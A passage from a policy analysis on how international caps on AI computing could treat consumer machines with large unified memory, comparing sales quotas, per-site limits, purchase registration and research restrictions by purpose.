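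A better version would limit how many machines with more than 128 GB of unified memory each company could sell per year. Only Apple makes such machines in large numbers today. A quota of 200,000, close to the recent pace for all large-memory machines, would keep the consumer share near 1 percent after three years even if governments cut data-center capacity by 90 percent. Buyers who want a large-memory Mac for ordinary reasons would pay more, and some would have to wait, as they did in 2026. Makers could avoid the quota by selling more 128 GB machines, so a quota meant to limit total output would eventually have to count them too.

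### Matching the rule to the purpose of the cap

| Option | To limit training | To limit total AI work | To limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt consumer machines, with a limit per machine | enough for now | enough while sales stay low | no effect |
| Limit memory per site | makes secret training networks harder | little effect | delays access to the largest models |
| Limit arithmetic per site | best match | little effect | no effect |
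| Limit fast links | weaker as training methods improve | almost no effect | slows the largest models |
| Register large purchases | reveals stockpiles | shows when sales are growing | misses single machines |
| Limit sales of large machines | rarely needed | strongest effect | slows the spread of new machines |

For a cap on training, it makes sense to exempt consumer machines up to a limit on arithmetic speed and to register bulk purchases. The main long-term risk is that better methods will make training possible on much weaker hardware. Governments could try to slow research on such methods instead of tracking computers. *Restricted Research*, part of the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict work on training methods designed for consumer hardware. This would put limits on scientists rather than computer owners, and it would be hard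 to enforce because the research needs little equipment.

A cap meant to limit the total work AI systems do should measure consumer machines by token output, because measuring them by memory would greatly overstate their contribution. Counting every machine isn't worthwhile at today's numbers. A government could instead collect sales figures and prepare a quota that takes effect when sales of large machines pass, for example, a million a year. The right trigger depends on how strict the cap is, because the same sales would give consumer machines about ten times the share under a 90 percent cut as under a freeze. The quota should take effect before that share becomes large, because governments could stop new sales much more easily than take machines back from people's homes.

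None of these options does much to prevent misuse by someone who already has a suitable machine and an open-weight model. Baker and colleagues find that verifying a cap on chip ownership is simpler than checking what people do with the chips, because inspectors only need to know how many there are. But counting chips is a weak safeguard against misuse, which may require only one unregistered Mac. Controls on which weights developers publish would apply earlier and affect fewer people, but they can't undo past releases.
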